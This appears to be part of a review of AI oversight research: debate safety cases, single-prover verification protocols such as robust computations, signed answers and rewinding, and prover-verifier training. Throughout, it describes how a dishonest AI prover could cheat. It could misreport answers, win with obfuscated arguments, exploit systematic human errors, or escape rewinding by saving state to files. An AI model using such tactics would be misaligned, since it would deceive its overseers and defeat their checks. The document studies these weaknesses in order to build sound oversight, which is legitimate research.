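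The checks in this model need not be independent, but the rate c must hold at every step, whatever the AI system has said and whatever mistakes the person has already made. Someone who repeats a mistake, or whom a persuasive answer can reliably mislead, does not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol only with language models, so nobody yet knows the values of c for real people and tasks.

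A 2020 experiment suggests that small checks can also be hard. William Saunders and colleagues gave each judge only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### The assumptions of a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how debate training might support one, and what would have to be true for the argument to work. Elasky and colleagues summarise its main assumptions:

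1. Debate gives a reward signal that developers can trust.
2. Training converges, meaning that the debaters settle on good strategies for the game.
3. The models explore enough strategies during training to find the ones that the game is supposed to reward.
4. Obfuscated arguments do not let a dishonest debater win.

The training experiments provide some evidence on the first two assumptions. In Kenton's mathematics debates, the reward signal stayed useful as long as critiques were short. Alice and Bob's results against earlier and later versions of each other were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no obvious cycles. But Alice's accuracy plateaued below the level possible with correct answers, and the researchers don't know why.

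*Can we trust the judge* reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater while the other stays fixed, to improve exploration. Bob could then search Alice's answers for flaws that a person might miss. The post proposes adding known human biases to this training and modeling the judge with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell true from false separately from any general tendency to say yes.

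Systematic human error threatens the first assumption most directly. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case, notes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that both the safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify such error as a weak point for debate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that more diverse juries might reduce the risk.

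### Could the experiments detect obfuscated arguments?

None of these experiments provides much evidence about the fourth assumption. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought researchers therefore had too little detailed evidence about the problem. He wanted more studies with human participants, as well as datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

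Beth Barnes, who helped identify the problem in 2020, agreed but preferred fewer debates, with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply. An experiment aiming for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes would instead test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably. Irving said this high standard had set Barnes's own experiments apart from some of the later ones. The 57.6% accuracy in Carro's study would fail by that standard, even though it was a significant improvement.

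Barnes also qualified her earlier evidence, saying that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and might have avoided obfuscation by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

Jacob Pfau, another co-author of the safety case, proposed a test of how often such evidence exists. The judge has to decide whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

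## Protocols that need no honest opponent

Debate works only if a capable opponent tries to expose false claims. Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any of their models, and in that case they can't count on an honest opponent. In 2026, researchers who work on proof systems went back to a single prover and looked for ways to check its claims with only a few human judgments. A theorem from 2024 shows that this is impossible in general, so each of their protocols needs an extra condition.

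### Why one prover is not enough for every computation

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) considers computations that put t questions to an oracle whose answers are random. It proves that no protocol with one prover lets a verifier check every such computation with far fewer than t questions of its own. This holds even if the protocol has many rounds or a cheating prover has limited computing power.

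For example, suppose a program asks a person 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. The number is odd, but the prover claims it is even. The prover picks one question at random, pretends the person gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do if that answer were real. The claim would then be true, and the verifier would have to accept it. The verifier can therefore detect the lie only by asking the person that question. If it asks 100 questions, it has a 1% chance of including that one. To accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most a third of the time, a verifier has to ask at least a third of the 10,000 questions.

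The theorem does not apply to debate, because an honest opponent who knows what the person would say can point out the altered answer, and the judge then has to ask only one question.

### Robust computations

In the example, one wrong answer is enough to change the result. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output.

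To get a false result accepted, the prover then has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, which random checks can detect. If ε is 1%, each check has at least a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, so the probability that 300 checks miss them all is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This holds whether there are 10,000 answers or 10 million. If ε is 0.1%, the same assurance takes about 3,000 checks.

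Sampling works only if the prover has settled on all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The prover must also have recorded the questions that the program would really ask, since it could otherwise fill the record with easy questions and answer them truthfully. Chen and colleagues' fastest protocol for robust computations handles both problems with hash functions:

1. The prover runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record.
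2. The prover gives a short argument that it has a record matching the fingerprint, and that the program, given those answers, asks exactly those questions and reaches the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions and misses the lies at most about 13% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this rate.

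Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so slightly different early answers can lead to many different lists of later questions. A prover that hadn't committed to one list could choose among them during the conversation. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start.

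In all these protocols, an honest prover must correctly predict the person's answer to every question, and the verifier rejects at the first mismatch. Suppose a language model predicts the person's answers correctly 99.5% of the time. Its mistakes are too few to change a 1%-robust result, yet it passes 300 checks only about 22% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an honest model from a dishonest one.

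### Low-degree oracles

Chen and colleagues' other protocol needs only one question to the oracle. The computation doesn't have to be robust, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial.

Suppose the oracle computes O(q) = q² + 1, modulo the prime 1,009, and the program queries it at 2, 4 and 6. The prover represents the queries with the polynomial G(z) = 2z, which equals 2, 4 and 6 at z = 1, 2 and 3, and the answers with F(z) = 4z² + 1, which equals 5, 17 and 37 at the same points. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the program reaches the claimed result with those queries and answers.

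To claim that the second answer is 18, the prover has to commit to a different polynomial, such as 3z² + 4z − 2, which gives 5, 18 and 37. The verifier picks a random z, say 10, and asks the oracle about G(10), which is 20. The oracle answers 401, but the false polynomial gives 338. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/1,009.

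The protocol assumes that SIS, a lattice problem, is hard to solve. The oracle must also answer questions that the program never asks, such as the one about 20. A database operator can answer them by extending the database's table to a polynomial, but a person cannot answer them, because the random point may not correspond to any question. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

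### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) replaces both robustness and the honest opponent with trust in a signer. The oracle digitally signs each answer, and the prover gives a short argument that it holds validly signed answers to all the program's questions. The prover would have to forge a signature to change even one answer.

This saves time for the verifier but not for the person acting as the oracle, who has to answer and sign every question before the prover can use the answers. It suits cases where one expert's judgment has to convince somebody else. In one of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, a doctor judges from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the employer needs to trust the conclusion without seeing the records. They also proved that, without signatures, no single-prover protocol can keep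 such data private for every computation that consults an oracle, a result that extends to debate.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic fingerprint with resetting the AI model. A developer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. A blockchain can't do this to a stranger's computer. The second answer cannot depend on the first question, because the restored model has no record of it.

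Suppose a prover claims to have three bits that all differ, which is impossible. The verifier picks two of them at random, asks for them one at a time, and checks that they differ. A prover that remembers its first answer can always pass by giving the opposite bit second. If the verifier restores the prover's state from before the first question when it asks the second, all three bits are in effect fixed beforehand. At least two of them are equal, so a random pair exposes the lie at least a third of the time.

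Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination uses copies of a debater in a similar way, but it still needs a competing debater to ask the questions. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier questions a single prover:

1. The prover runs the program and encodes a record of the whole run, including the person's claimed answers, with an error-correcting code. It doesn't send this long message.
2. Whenever the verifier wants to read one place in the message, it restores the prover to its state just after it computed the message, and asks for that place.
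3. The verifier reads a few places to check that the record is close to that of a valid run. It then samples some of the claimed answers and puts the same questions to the person.

Two provers that cannot communicate could do the same job less efficiently. The verifier would question one of them throughout, then repeat one randomly chosen question to the other and compare the two answers. Suppose the verifier in a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and rejects a false claim at least two thirds of the time. The two-prover version is only guaranteed to reject it at least 0.67% of the time, so it needs many more repetitions.

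The table compares the resources needed by the four protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The program's ℓ questions are arranged in d levels, and the questions in each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. D is the depth of the program's circuit, n is the length of its input and m is the length of its output.

| Protocol | Main requirements | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time |
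|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | robust computation | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Chen and colleagues, with hash functions | robust computation, prover with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | low-degree oracle, prover with limited computing power | 1 | n |
| Guan and colleagues | robust computation, prover that the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after one-time preparation |

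For a program with a million questions and 1% robustness, εℓ is 10,000. The verifier in the first row does work on the order of 10,000 × D per level, while the rewinding verifier's work hardly depends on the size of the program. The rewindable proof is also sound against provers with unlimited computing power and uses no cryptography, so it doesn't rely on the hardness assumptions that AI is now bringing under closer scrutiny.

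The guarantee fails if a cheating model can store anything outside the saved state. In the three-bit example, a prover would always pass if it could write its first answer to a file and read the file after the restoration. AI agents commonly use files and web services, so a developer would have to restore those too or block access to them. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices.

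### Tests on handwritten digits and hash functions

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had used for a small debate experiment in 2018. The oracle was a classifier that guesses the digit from only six nonzero pixels of an image, and it was correct for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The program queried the oracle on many random views of the same image and reported whether a majority of the guesses were a given digit.

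They ran the protocol on up to 50 images at each size, with an error probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. The table gives medians for some of the sizes. The last two columns are multiples of the time it took to run the program directly.

| Questions in the program | Questions the verifier asked | Time to run the program | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
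| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions regardless of the program's size. At the largest size, the program itself asked about 840,000 times as many. The verifier needed so few because the programs were so robust that about 31% of the answers had to be wrong to produce a false result. If 1% had been enough, the same error probability would have required about 2,800 questions.

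The verifier saved running time only when the program had more than about seven million questions. Guan and colleagues consider this comparison pessimistic, because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table, where each lookup took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person needed a minute for each answer, asking 76 questions instead of 256 would save three hours.

The experiment doesn't show that this task needs a prover, because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful for programs that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the tested programs did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected images whose 256-question programs were at least 12.5% robust. They drew the views at random, whereas the debaters in the 2018 experiment chose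 which pixels to reveal. The researchers didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a real model would have to copy its state every time the verifier read from the record.

In a second test, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, a current SNARK-type system, with rewinding. Flock proves large batches of runs of the hash function BLAKE3 and involves no oracle. The change made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, cutting the time for the largest batch from 19.8 seconds to 10.6.

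Part of the gain came from not hashing long messages or encoding them in full, and the rest came from a lower security level. Flock targets 128 bits of security because a cheating prover can retry in private. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees every failure. Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough in that setting, since a cheating prover would need roughly a trillion attempts.

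### Training models to give checkable answers

Chen and Guan's protocols protect against every prover that meets their conditions. Other researchers train models to produce answers that a weaker verifier can check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which a prover and a weaker verifier play against or with each other during training. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day study similar games in their work on neural interactive proofs. Zhang and colleagues explain that both groups investigate when the stable outcomes of such a game correspond to a valid proof system. Any guarantee then depends on training reaching such an outcome. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

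*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) treats checkability and correctness as separate properties of a prover. A prover is checkable if some verifier always accepts its correct answers and no adversarial proof can make that verifier accept a wrong one. A model may fail on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others. The paper therefore uses one fixed model to solve the problem and requires a second model to write a proof of the first model's answer.

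Self-proving models, from Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, keep a stronger guarantee because only the prover learns. The verifier is a fixed, handwritten program that is sound against every prover. Training affects only how often the verifier accepts the model's correct answers. But the method works only for computations that already have an interactive proof, which most questions of human judgment lack.

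*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives up formal soundness and tests whether language models without special training can separate reliable answers from unreliable ones by questioning one another as prover and verifier. Zhang and colleagues used this setup on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

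### Are human judgments robust?

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for expecting robustness. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being correct would not mean much. Developers can also add redundancy by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy doesn't help with Chen and colleagues' main example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose a program approves a contract only if a person approves each of its 1,000 clauses. One wrong answer can change the result. If the program instead asks 101 people about each clause and takes the majority, it asks 101,000 questions, but 51 wrong answers about one clause can still change the result. Those 51 are only 0.05% of the answers, so the verifier would need about 5,900 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a lie, whereas asking one person about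 every clause takes only 1,000 questions.

Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. If a program checks whether most published papers support a claim, many wrong answers may leave a clear majority intact, but one wrong answer can overturn a bare majority. Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness on every input, so it excludes the program if even one claim it might check has only a bare majority. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input in question, so their protocol can still handle claims with a clear majority.

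The verifier still has to know how robust the computation is. For the digit programs, Guan and colleagues could calculate the robustness exactly because they knew all the votes. In general, neither protocol tests for robustness, and a false result can pass if the computation is less robust than the verifier assumes. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar assumption, stability, but fails more safely. Buhl and colleagues explain that it returns no answer when an argument is unstable. In the October 2026 debate protocol, Bob can also win by showing that an argument is too sensitive, but a single-prover protocol has no opponent to do this.

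A robust computation could also tolerate some human error. If its result stays correct with 2% wrong answers, a developer can allow 1% for people's mistakes and use random checks to rule out misreporting of more than 1% of the answers. This works only if people are wrong on at most 1% of the questions that the program actually asks. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving warns that trained debaters may ask people very different questions from the ones they normally receive. People who are right about nearly all ordinary questions could be wrong about most of these. A fixed program gives the prover less freedom to seek out such questions, provided the prover didn't write it.

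A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could measure the error rate without known correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to have larger, more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise the tolerance until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which sets the tolerance by what is practical rather than what is safe. The commenter also doubted that arguments about one question could be robust if errors are counted over all possible questions. The answers that matter to any one question are such a small fraction of the total that all of them could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

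Both single-prover approaches also need someone to write a complete description of the computation before the prover starts, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. In debate, Alice can propose a new breakdown for each question. No such description exists for tasks that people don't know how to do, and Chen and colleagues list these tasks as an open problem. An AI system could write the program itself, but a proof would then show only that the program gave a certain result. Somebody would still have to check that the program asks the right questions, and Google's experts missed serious flaws in a checking program they had written themselves.
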